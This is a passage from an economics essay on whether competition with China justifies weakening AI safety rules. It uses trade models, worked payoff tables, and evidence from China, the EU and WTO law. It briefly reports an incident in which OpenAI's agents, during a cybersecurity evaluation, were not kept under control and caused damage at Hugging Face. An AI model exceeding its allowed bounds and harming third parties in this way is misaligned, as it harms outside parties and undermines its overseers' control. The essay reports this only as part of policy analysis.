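In the Brander-Spencer model, a fixed cost of this kind does not affect competition. When a firm decides whether to sell one more unit, it compares the extra revenue with the extra cost, and a fixed cost changes neither. Suppose the home firm must pay 50 for an audit. It earns 350 instead of 400, but it and its foreign rival still sell 20 units each. Abolishing the audit saves the home firm 50 and takes nothing from the rival. The country gains if the audit prevented less than 50 of harm and loses if it prevented more, just as it would if there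 were no rival. For such rules, rivalry adds nothing to the weight of compliance costs, whereas in the previous case it could add up to a third.

The harm may not depend on sales either. According to METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The damage came from testing, so it would have been the same if OpenAI had never sold the model. Securing a test environment is also mostly a fixed cost, so excusing the champion from it would not increase its sales in this trade model.

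A fixed cost does matter if it is large enough to keep a firm out of the market, as in the example of Boeing and Airbus deciding whether to build a new aircraft. It might also matter to a company so short of cash that paying for an audit means running fewer experiments. California's law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so both cases are rather unlikely there.

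Delay matters more. Suppose a new AI model would cut the home firm's unit cost from 40 to 34, but a rule makes the firm test it for three months first. During those months the firm earns profit at a rate of 400 a year instead of 576, so it loses 44, and the foreign firm earns 19 more. If the foreign firm did not react to the home firm's lower cost, the home firm would lose only about 32 from the delay. The rule therefore shifts rents to the foreign firm, but only during the three months of testing.

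The effect can last longer if it changes how much research the firms do. A company that expects to wait before using its results gains less from them, so it may do less research. In Spencer and Brander's R&D model, the foreign firm would normally respond by doing more. This is the strongest form of the competition argument about profit, because it explains how a rule that costs little money could still reduce a country's lead. But the effect depends on what the rule delays. If a company must test a model before releasing it, its researchers can start on the next one in the meantime, whereas a rule that stopped training would delay their work directly.

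Sturm reports that Alistair Ulph found in 1996 that governments have less reason to relax environmental standards when firms can invest in R&D. In *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade* (1994), Ulph notes that firms competing in quantities already overinvest in R&D for strategic reasons. A likely explanation for the 1996 result is that a weaker rule encourages still more of this spending, and the waste offsets part of the gain. The result isn't general. With less restrictive assumptions, and with research that can also make pollution cheaper to remove, the best standard may be weaker or stricter than the efficient one.

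In Neary's version, a firm that decides how much to invest in clean technology before it competes in quantities will invest too little, even when it pays a tax equal to all the damage it does. Dirtier production costs less, and the foreign firm sells less when it expects a lower-cost competitor. A government that can also subsidise exports should then set the tax above the damage to bring pollution back to the efficient level. An AI company that decides on its safety measures well before it sells a model could be in the same position. Competition would already be making it too careless, and the best policy would combine a subsidy with a charge greater than the harm it causes.

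### Subsidies and the safety tax

Paying for compliance works in the example because the rule determines how safe the product is. More general help, such as cheap computing power, leaves that decision to the company. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the effects of this kind of help in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

In one model, AI developers race for a prize of fixed size. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely, which would hurt all the developers and wipe out the prize. How hard the choice is depends on the "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When the tax is high, a developer that improves performance must spend much more just to stay as safe as before.

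If the government, or whoever controls the supply of computing power, offers all developers the same discount, the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether a developer's systems become more or less safe as it scales up spending on performance and safety together. If they become less safe, the discount makes a disaster more likely. An equal discount is the case closest to American policy, since the American champion is a group of laboratories that race one another.

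A discount for a single developer can work better, but it has to be huge. If computing power is cheap enough for the favoured developer, it gets so far ahead that the others practically can't compete, and it can then put its resources into safety. A moderate discount may reduce safety instead. Jensen and colleagues computed an example in which one developer is twice as productive as the other and a favoured developer pays half price. When the safety tax is high enough in that example, the safest policy is to give neither developer a discount. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival doesn't reliably help, because the rival may cut corners to keep up.

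Supporters of a national champion sometimes say that a comfortable lead would let it be careful. Jensen and colleagues partly support this, but only for leads large enough to end the race. They checked their results numerically at many settings but did not prove them. They also assumed that developers care about winning and not about having powerful AI sooner, and they note that otherwise even an enormous discount might not make the race safe.

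The model by Jensen and colleagues has no legal safety rule and no market in which firms sell a product, so it can't show how large the rents from a weaker rule would be. It does suggest attaching conditions to any public help. For later research, they propose studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

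## When the profit case weakens or reverses

The Brander-Spencer result assumes a market with one firm in each country, where both firms choose quantities and earn good profits. Economists soon began changing these conditions and found that the gain from helping a home firm often shrinks and sometimes turns into a loss. Frontier AI differs from the original market in most of the ways they studied.

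### Competition on price

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) found that a government should usually tax an exporter that competes this way, not subsidise it. A subsidy leads the home firm to cut its price, and its rival then cuts its price too, whereas a tax leads both firms to raise their prices.

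Suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's sales equal 50 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. With unit costs of 40, each firm charges 60, sells 20 units and earns 400, as it did when the firms competed on quantity.

| | No policy | Subsidy of 15 | Best tax (about 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home firm's price | 60 | 52 | 61.4 |
| Foreign firm's price | 60 | 58 | 60.4 |
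| Home firm's sales | 20 | 27 | 18.8 |
| National gain | 400 | 324 | 401.8 |
| Foreign firm's profit | 400 | 324 | 414.4 |

Under price competition, the subsidy of 15 that gained the country 50 under quantity competition loses it 76. The best tax gains the country less than 2, while the untaxed foreign firm gains about 14. The government therefore has good reason not to help the home firm when firms compete on price, but little reason to tax it. If the products were identical, price competition would push the price down to 40, leaving no profit to shift.

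Eaton and Grossman trace both results to how the home firm expects its rival to respond. A Cournot firm assumes that its rival's output won't change, which is too pessimistic, and a subsidy makes the firm less cautious. A Bertrand firm is too optimistic because it assumes that its rival's price won't change, and a tax makes it less aggressive. If a single home firm sells everything abroad and foresees its rival's response correctly, the government should neither tax nor subsidize it. The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued that firms learn their rivals' true responses when market conditions change often, as they do in AI.

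Barrett finds a similar reversal for environmental standards, and Ulph adds that, under price competition, governments err further towards strictness with standards than with emission taxes. In the example above, suppose again that 6 of the home firm's unit cost goes on a safety rule. Dropping the rule raises the firm's profit to about 520, but the country gains only if the rule was preventing less than 5.26 of harm per unit, compared with 7.33 under quantity competition. The threshold is now below the rule's own cost of 6, partly because the foreign firm responds with a lower price and partly because the home firm sells more units, all of them less safe. These results don't make a general case for strict rules, because Ulph also finds that governments set emission taxes too low under price competition when firms use their R&D strategically as well.

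AI companies seem to compete on price. They publish prices for subscriptions and for each unit of text a model handles. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's Ergo model passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. This looks like Bertrand competition between products of different quality.

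But the same companies commit to computing capacity years ahead. If that capacity is scarce when they set their prices, the result may be the one the Cournot model predicts, as Kreps and Scheinkman showed. Harris (1990), in *The New Protectionism Revisited*, found some consensus among economists that the Cournot model suits the long run, in which firms choose how much capacity to build. He also noted that price wars are common in industries with high fixed costs and low costs per unit, and that rent-shifting is hardly relevant while prices are that low. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, although answering each request also takes computing power. The industry probably behaves more like the Cournot model when chips are short and the Bertrand model when there is spare capacity.

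The competition argument is stronger if firms compete mainly through R&D. Brander describes work by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger in which research lowers a firm's expected cost and the firms then compete on either price or quantity. In both cases, when one firm does more research, its rival's best response is to do less. A government that doesn't know whether firms compete on price or quantity can therefore be more confident about helping their research than about helping their exports. The result assumes that research doesn't change how widely costs may vary, which is doubtful for AI, where an expensive experiment may produce either nothing or a large advance. The result also supports relaxing only rules that slow research, not those that merely delay a release.

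### More than one champion

American AI labs take customers from one another as well as from foreign firms. *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries* (Dixit, 1984) shows how this kind of competition can reverse the case for a subsidy. Each home firm ignores the profit that its extra sales take from other home firms. A subsidy makes this worse, and if there are enough home firms, the damage outweighs the profit they gain from foreign firms.

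In the Cournot example, the best policy depends on the number of home firms. The price is again 100 minus total output, and every firm has a unit cost of 40. The home country does best when its firms sell 30 units in total, however many foreign firms there are. One home firm facing one foreign firm sells only 20, so a subsidy helps. Two home firms facing one foreign firm already sell 30, so neither a subsidy nor a tax helps. Three sell 36, so the best policy is a tax of 5 per unit, which reduces their sales to 30 and raises the national gain from 432 to 450. A subsidy of 15 per unit, the best policy for a single champion, would reduce the national gain from 432 to 162.

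In this example, helping home firms pays only if they do not outnumber the foreign firms. That condition holds even if American models are better than Chinese ones or one country's firms have lower costs, provided that the firms within each country are alike and all of them stay in the market.

The weight a regulator should give to compliance costs also depends on the number of home and foreign firms. With *n* home firms and *m* foreign ones, a small increase in the home firms' unit costs loses the country 2(*m* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) dollars for every dollar added to their costs. The figure of four-thirds in the previous section assumes one firm on each side.

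| Home firms | Foreign firms | What a dollar of compliance cost costs the country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | $1.11 |
| 2 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | $0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | $0.67 |

The figure can fall below a dollar because a cost that all the home firms bear also stops them from undercutting one another, and foreign buyers pay part of that cost through higher prices.

AI's place in this table depends on which firms count as rivals. The draft bill in Congress named four American developers. China has at least four that sell general-purpose models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If all of them compete on equal terms with the Americans, rivalry adds about a ninth to the weight of compliance costs. But the best Chinese models are some months behind. If customers see only one Chinese developer as an alternative, rivalry reduces the weight by a third. Counting Meta and Amazon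 as American competitors would lower it further, while counting more Chinese firms, such as Alibaba, would raise it.

All the buyers in the example live in a third country, but many of the American laboratories' customers are American and would also pay the higher prices. Eaton and Grossman show that a production subsidy can benefit the country in that case, because firms in an oligopoly charge more than their products cost to make and people buy too little. This is a reason to keep the cost of AI down, but it does not depend on competition with China. Brander points out that governments would have the same incentive to subsidise oligopolies if there were no foreign trade.

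### Researchers and chips

In the original model, a firm that wants to produce more can hire workers without taking them from any other profitable firm. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman's 1986 model, which Brander summarises, drops this assumption. Several industries each have one home and one foreign firm, and all of them need scientists, whose number is fixed. If every product needs scientists in a fixed proportion, one home firm can expand only when another contracts. The country's gain in one industry is offset by its loss in another, and an equal subsidy to all the industries achieves nothing when they are alike. If firms can partly replace scientists with other workers, the subsidy regains some of its value.

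AI researchers are scarce in this sense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that top engineers attract eight- or nine-figure offers. When pay is that high, laboratories that all received a subsidy would spend part of it bidding the same people away from one another. But researchers can move between countries, and Alistair Ulph and Alan Winters found that R&D subsidies become attractive because they draw scientists from abroad. Relaxing a safety rule also differs from paying a subsidy because it may free scarce researchers from compliance work. The country would still suffer whatever harm that work was preventing, and a laboratory that hires outside evaluators may not free many researchers.

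A shortage of chips limits AI laboratories in both the United States and China. If all the American laboratories are waiting for the same chips, weaker safety rules can't make them all larger, and much of any extra money will go to the companies that design and make the chips. The shortage is worse in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

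A chip shortage abroad weakens the competition argument. Burdening a home firm causes a strategic loss because the foreign firm expands, and a foreign firm already selling all that its chips allow cannot expand. In the example with one firm on each side, each dollar of a small rise in compliance cost then costs the country exactly a dollar, without the extra third. This applies less to Chinese models with downloadable weights, since customers can run them on their own chips.

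### New firms

*Up Your Average Cost Curve* (Horstmann and Markusen, 1985) examines what happens when new firms can enter until none of them earns excess profit. Brander reports that in most of the paper's cases, a subsidy or tariff left the country that used it worse off. The help attracted more firms than the market needed, so each produced less and spread its fixed costs over fewer units, which raised its average cost. Weaker AI safety rules or public help would waste money in the same way if they encouraged six laboratories to train similar models where four would have been enough.

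Etro (2011), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, reached the opposite conclusion. He found that if foreign firms can enter and leave freely, a government should always subsidise its exporter, whether firms compete on price or quantity. Suppose foreign firms enter and leave until the Cournot price settles at 60, where they just cover their fixed costs. If the home firm's costs fall, it sells more, some foreign firms leave, and the price stays at 60. A dollar of compliance cost then costs the country two dollars, the maximum in the straight-line example. Etro adds that the case for a subsidy also holds with several home firms, as long as some foreign firms are still entering.

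The two results differ mainly in which firms enter. In Etro's model, the home firms keep their gains because no new home firm enters to compete for them. Unlike a subsidy to a chosen firm, a weaker safety rule applies to every home developer, including new ones. Amazon released Ergo's weights only in December 2026, so even a laboratory that has beaten its Chinese rivals may face another American company selling something similar for less.

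Etro's result also requires foreign firms to leave when their profits fall. A Chinese developer with a wealthy parent company or government support might stay anyway. If it did leave, anyone could still copy the weights it had already published, and other companies could keep competing by selling access to the model.

Entry is harder at the frontier, because training the best models costs billions of dollars. Brander notes that when firms differ, the better ones may earn lasting profits even though the last firm to enter earns none. A leading laboratory could earn such profits if customers will pay much more for the best model than for one that is a few months old.

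### Are there profits to shift?

So far the profits are uneven. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Karpf reports that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Two good quarters don't establish that Anthropic earns rents, because its investors still have years of losses to recover.

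OpenAI's losses don't prove that there will never be rents, because a company may lose money while it builds something that pays well later. But companies that expect a large prize also spend money competing for it. If four laboratories each spend $3 billion for an equal chance at a prize worth $12 billion, the winner will look extremely successful, but the four together will have earned nothing. Helping them spend more would not make the country richer unless it reduced the share of the prize that went to foreigners.

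Cheap models limit the profit a laboratory can make from being ahead. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report which found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. A laboratory can't charge much for work that one of these models does nearly as well. Its rents have to come from work that only the newest models can do, and they last only until the others catch up. On this view, a rule that shortens the lead by two weeks puts at risk roughly two weeks of the premium that customers pay for the best model.

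Large rents would be unusual by historical standards. Harris cites an estimate by Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller that monopoly rents in American manufacturing were between 3% and 4% of the sector's value added. He concludes that a country might gain very little by shifting them. Frontier AI may be an exception.

Some of the rents may go to employees rather than shareholders. Harris discusses evidence from Lawrence Katz and Lawrence Summers that certain industries pay much more than others for similar workers, with wages in petroleum 29% above the average. If AI researchers earn far more than they could elsewhere, the difference is also a rent, and it counts towards US national income when they live and pay tax in the United States. A laboratory that reports a loss could therefore still earn rents for the country through its payroll. This supports the competition argument, although few politicians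 would want to defend weaker safety rules by saying they raise AI engineers' pay.

The profit case also weakens when shareholders live abroad. Brander notes that profits paid to foreign owners presumably shouldn't count in national welfare, even though taxpayers at home still fund the subsidy. If the government weakens a safety rule instead, people at home bear the harm. In the Cournot example with one firm on each side, dropping a rule that costs 6 per unit benefits the country as long as the rule prevents less than 7.33 of harm. If foreigners own 18% of the home firm, that break-even point falls to 6, so foreign rivalry no longer justifies accepting more harm than the rule costs. Taxes on the firm's profits would reduce this effect by keeping part of the foreigners' share at home. Foreign ownership matters for the AI laboratories because the Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's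 largest shareholders, and foreign investors will be able to buy into Anthropic when it lists its shares.

### Standards that raise profits

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety rule need not be a pure cost to the firms that have to follow it, although all these calculations treat it as one. In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They first agree how to split the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Each pays the full cost of its own investment but receives only part of the revenue, so both invest too little.

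In the simplest version of the model, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 when there are no rules, and each company earns 0.1875 if they split revenue evenly. If a regulator requires a level of at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by investing less than it promised. The rule makes the promise credible, much as a subsidy makes the home firm's threat credible in the Brander-Spencer model. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives each company some revenue, there are standards that benefit both, though the general proof covers only small increases above the safety levels the companies would choose anyway.

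A weak rule that applies to the wrong company can reduce safety. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the two companies would have reached without any rule, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer then stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer earns more than before, and the specialist earns almost nothing. Governments that want to protect their laboratories from regulation often propose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. In this economic model, such a policy can make products less safe and move profit from the companies that use AI to the companies that develop it.

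Laufer and colleagues' model has no foreign firm, so it can't show whether well-placed standards would help American developers against Chinese ones. Companies in the model also gain from safety because their customers pay for it. A hospital may well pay more for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, so a standard that guarantees fewer mistakes could be profitable. But Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI to keep its agents under control, and a safety rule against such external harm usually remains a cost to the developer.

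## What happens when rivals relax their rules too

In the calculations so far, the foreign firm can change its output or price, but the foreign government does nothing while the home country subsidises its firm or drops a safety rule. That is unrealistic, because a foreign government can read the same economics and also wants to please its own firms.

### Two governments, two subsidies

In the earlier example of competition on quantity, the price is 100 minus total output and each firm has a unit cost of 40. These numbers, like all the payoffs below, are invented to illustrate the logic. A government acting alone does best with a subsidy of 15 per unit. If the foreign government pays s* per unit, the home government's best subsidy falls to (60 − s*)/4, because a subsidised rival leaves less profit to win. When both governments respond to each other this way, each pays 12 per unit.

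| National gain (home, foreign) | Foreign government pays nothing | Foreign government pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Home government pays nothing | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Home government pays 12 | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The home country is better off paying the subsidy whether or not the foreign government pays one. It nets 448 instead of 400 if the foreign government doesn't pay, and 288 instead of 256 if it does. The foreign government faces the same choice, so both pay and each country nets 288 instead of the 400 it would get if neither paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Brander notes that the subsidy game has this form when the two countries are alike.

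Taxpayers bear the loss. Each firm's profit, including the subsidy, rises from 400 to 576, while taxpayers in each exporting country pay 288. Buyers in the third country gain 352 from lower prices and larger purchases, more than the 224 that the two exporting countries lose together.

### The same game with safety rules

Now suppose each country has a safety rule that costs its firm 6 per unit and prevents harm of 7 per unit. The table gives the national gain when all the harm stays in the country whose firm causes it, and when half of it falls on the rival country.

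| | Harm stays at home | Half the harm crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 400 each | 400 each |
| One drops it | 408 for that country, 324 for the other | 492 for that country, 240 for the other |
| Both drop it | 330 each | 330 each |

When each firm's harm falls only on its own country, a country that drops the rule alone gains 8 and leaves the other 76 worse off. The other country then does slightly better by dropping its rule too, ending up with 330 instead of 324. Each firm now sells 22 units at a price of 56 and earns 484, but each country suffers harm of 154. Each country is 70 worse off than at the start, while its firm earns 84 more. Both champions would therefore lobby against an agreement to keep the rule, although the agreement would benefit both countries.

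Buyers in the third country gain 168 here, slightly more than the two exporting countries lose, because the harm is only just above the cost of preventing it. If the rule prevented more than about 7.64 of harm per unit, the world as a whole would lose as well.

The foreign government's decision has little effect on what the home government should do. When the foreign country keeps its rule, the home country benefits from dropping its own if the home rule prevents less than 7.33 of harm per unit. When the foreign country has already dropped its rule, the threshold is 7.27. In this example, a lax rival makes the home country poorer but doesn't give it a better reason to relax its own rule.

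Governments are much more tempted to relax a rule when some of the harm falls abroad. If half of it does, a country that relaxes alone gains 92 instead of 8, because it keeps all of its firm's extra profit and suffers only half the damage. If both countries relax, each still ends up with 330, because each suffers half of its own harm and half of the other's. More valuable rules are also at risk, since a country acting alone now gains by dropping any rule that prevents less than 14.67 of harm per unit. If a rule costing 6 prevents harm of 14, each government still has a reason to drop it, and when both do, each country is left with 176 instead of 400.

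Much of the harm feared from AI is of this kind. An AI agent can break into a computer abroad as easily as one at home, and a disease designed with a model's help would spread across borders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. But if foreign models already harm Americans, the United States would benefit from Chinese safety rules, as China would from American ones.

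Governments that can't resist helping their firms would do less damage by paying the firms' compliance costs than by relaxing the rule. If both governments keep the rule and cover its cost of 6 per unit, each country nets 352, however much harm the rule prevents. They still face a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one.

### Why subsidy wars have limits

Governments saw the danger of subsidy wars and wrote rules against them. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement in force since 1995 bans subsidies conditional on exporting, the kind in the Brander-Spencer model. Members can also challenge other subsidies that favour particular firms or industries if these harm another member's trade. A government that has shown that subsidised imports injure its own producers can instead impose a countervailing duty, which is a tariff on those imports of up to the size of the subsidy.

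These limits are only partly effective. A countervailing duty protects only the market of the country that imposes it, not sales in third countries. Disputes can last many years, as the ones over Airbus and Boeing did. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Still, a government that pays an export subsidy breaks a written rule and can expect a response.

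A government that weakens an AI safety rule usually breaks no trade rule. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy involves the government giving money, giving up revenue it is owed, or providing goods or services. Excusing a company from testing its model is none of these. The agreement also covers only goods, whereas AI companies mostly sell a service over the internet. The WTO's agreement on services contains little on subsidies beyond a provision that members should negotiate about them. A countervailing duty would also be hard to calculate, because customs officials would have to estimate what the skipped audit would have cost.

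Some trade agreements address this problem for older kinds of regulation. In the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, the three governments recognised that it was inappropriate to attract investment by relaxing health, safety or environmental measures, but the only remedy was consultation. Later American agreements made similar promises enforceable, but these provisions have been hard to use. In 2017 the United States lost a labour law case against Guatemala because it had not proved that Guatemala's poor enforcement affected trade in the way the treaty required. The United States and China have no trade agreement with such a promise.

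In the 1930s, the economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbour" for policies meant to benefit one country at the expense of the rest. Aaronson (2025) applies the term to AI in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*. Her extreme example is the American effort to limit China's access to chips, personal data and capital. She argues that governments which shape regulation to favour local AI firms may breach trade rules against discrimination and, over time, reduce trust between countries.

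The payoffs above fit Robinson's definition well, since the relaxing country gains 8 and its neighbour loses 76. But the legal point helps less with weak rules than with biased ones, because a rule that is equally weak for everyone does not burden foreign developers more than domestic ones and so is not discriminatory. Aaronson notes that trade agreements also contain exceptions that let governments protect public health, privacy or national security. The agreements therefore leave room for strict AI laws but do not require them.

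A country with a large market can avoid part of the problem by applying its rules to every company that sells there, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. If the third country in the example required every seller to follow the safety rule, neither exporting government could help its firm by dropping its own version. This works only for harm from products sold there. It would not cover an accident during a developer's own tests, or an attack using a model released elsewhere.

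Countries that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason for restraint. Suppose each country keeps its rule until the other drops its own, and then abandons it for good. If all the harm stays at home, a country that drops its rule first gains 8 once and then loses 70 in every later round. A government will keep the rule if it values each round at more than about 10% of the one before, which nearly any government would. If half the harm crosses the border, the one-time gain is 92 and the threshold rises to 57%.

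The threat of retaliation works only if each government can see what the other is doing, which is harder with safety rules than with subsidies. A subsidy usually shows up in a budget, while a regulator can enforce rules less strictly without any change in the law. The threat also depends on there being later rounds. Someone who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" thinks one round may settle everything, and so would have little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

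### Have AI rivals followed each other down?

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China already has an extensive framework for AI risks, although Americans who make the competition argument often assume that Chinese firms face no comparable burden. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, providers wait for the regulator to accept their filing before they launch. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. American federal law has no comparable requirements.

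These rules burden Chinese firms differently than a frontier safety law would. Much of the assessment concerns a model's outputs, including whether they contain politically forbidden content. The 2023 measures exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model, or sell access to it abroad, without going through the filing process. Supporters of the competition argument are right that such rules may hardly slow China's frontier research, but it would be wrong to say that Chinese developers face no rules.

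Recent changes in China have mostly been towards more caution. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese ones, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. This autumn, however, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid outside evaluators to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

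These steps were voluntary, and a handful of examples can't show how the rest of the industry behaves. But the Chinese government is moving in the same direction. Thorbecke reports that officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, and that a policy framework released in September adds the risk of losing control of AI. She attributes this partly to self-interest, since a ruling party preoccupied with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. China does not seem to be following the United States in relaxing rules, since it was adding them while the Trump administration was trying to remove them.

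The European Union looks more like a follower. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm done by AI, in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

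Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that people promoting the change spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time. The official reasons, listed in the European Parliament briefing, were missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards that companies were meant to follow. The delay might have happened anyway, so it is hard to attribute it to foreign competition.

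The amendment also tightened the Act in one respect. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The main duties on the most capable general models, which matter most to a race at the frontier, remain in place, so worries about competition have so far led the EU to loosen mainly other rules.

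Claims of a race to the bottom have a longer history in environmental and labour rules, where the evidence is mixed. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found in 2002 that American states responded to one another's environmental policies mainly by tightening their own when a neighbour with strict rules tightened further. Lax neighbours had little effect. David Konisky (2007) found that how vigorously states enforced federal pollution laws depended partly on enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. But states responded to both stricter and laxer competitors, whereas in a race to the bottom they would have followed only the laxer ones.

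The evidence on labour is less comforting. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found that when other countries weakened their labour standards between 1985 and 2002, a country tended to weaken its own. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves, and strongest where standards were already weak. Governments could respond to each other in a similar way on AI, enforcing safety rules less strictly without repealing them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has called a full spiral of this kind "mutually assured deregulation".

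### "Not until China acts"

Many people conclude from this that a country should wait. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the view that American regulation of AI makes no sense without some agreement with China. He traces this view to the worries that the United States will fall behind if it restrains its developers and China doesn't, and that the rules will achieve nothing because the same harms will come from China anyway.

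Sunstein replies that this depends on what a rule is for. The Clean Air Act prevents harm to Americans whatever China does, so nobody says that the United States should go without it until China passes its own. AI companies are already subject to the law on fraud, trespass and libel, and few people would suspend it until Chinese companies face the same. Sunstein imagines a commission that builds on this older law to protect property and cybersecurity. Such a commission might be a bad idea for other reasons, but China's inaction would be mostly irrelevant.

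The example with two governments supports him on harm that stays within the country, because the foreign country's choice barely changes the break-even point. Nearly every rule worth having when China has one is still worth having when China doesn't.

Sunstein's reply is less complete for a disaster that would hit everyone. Matt Reardon, a reader who commented on the essay, objected that the present debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect against existential risk, which directly restrict research where the winner might take all. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing such a disaster. The total risk is 19%, and an American rule that made American laboratories perfectly safe would reduce it to 10%. If the Chinese risk were 90%, the same rule would reduce the total only from 91% to 90%. The claim that unilateral rules are pointless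 is therefore nearly true if a disaster from China is almost certain, but quite wrong if the two countries' laboratories are about equally dangerous.

Sunstein accepts part of the opposing case. He thinks an international agreement is immensely important, and he warns that a rule against AI cyberattacks would backfire if it also held back AI that defends against them. He also considers whether a country should hold off on regulating so that it has something to offer in negotiations. Drawing on climate policy, he thinks domestic rules are more likely to spur other countries to act, though he admits he hasn't argued this in full.

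Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. A Chinese official could have as much reason to wait for the United States to act as an American official could have to wait for China, and if both governments waited, neither would act.

### A stag hunt

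Some people think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the others do, and to chase rabbits if they don't, because a lone stag hunter goes hungry. Both outcomes are stable, but everyone prefers the stag. In AI policy, this would mean that each country prefers to keep its safety rules if the other does, and relaxes them only because it expects the other to.

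Babic and Wong argue that players in a race compete for something only one of them can have. An AI model isn't like that, because one country's use of it doesn't stop another from using it. People outside China, for example, can download and use DeepSeek's models. In Babic and Wong's version of the stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other, and partly the gain from trade.

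This doesn't quite settle which game the two countries are playing. That depends on whether a country gains by relaxing its rules while the other holds back, which can happen even if both can use the same AI models. In the example with harm of 7 per unit, it does gain. The game is a stag hunt if half the harm crosses the border and the rule prevents between 14.67 and 16 of harm per unit. At 15, a country that relaxes alone gets 396, less than the 400 it gets from mutual restraint. But once the other has relaxed, it gets 154 by relaxing too and 144 by holding out. That range is narrow, although a different economic model could easily widen it.

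In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomatic reassurance isn't enough, because each country wants to relax its rule even when it is sure that the other won't. In the stag hunt just described, each country keeps its rule if it is at least 71% confident that the other will do the same, so better information could be enough to keep both rules in place without penalties.

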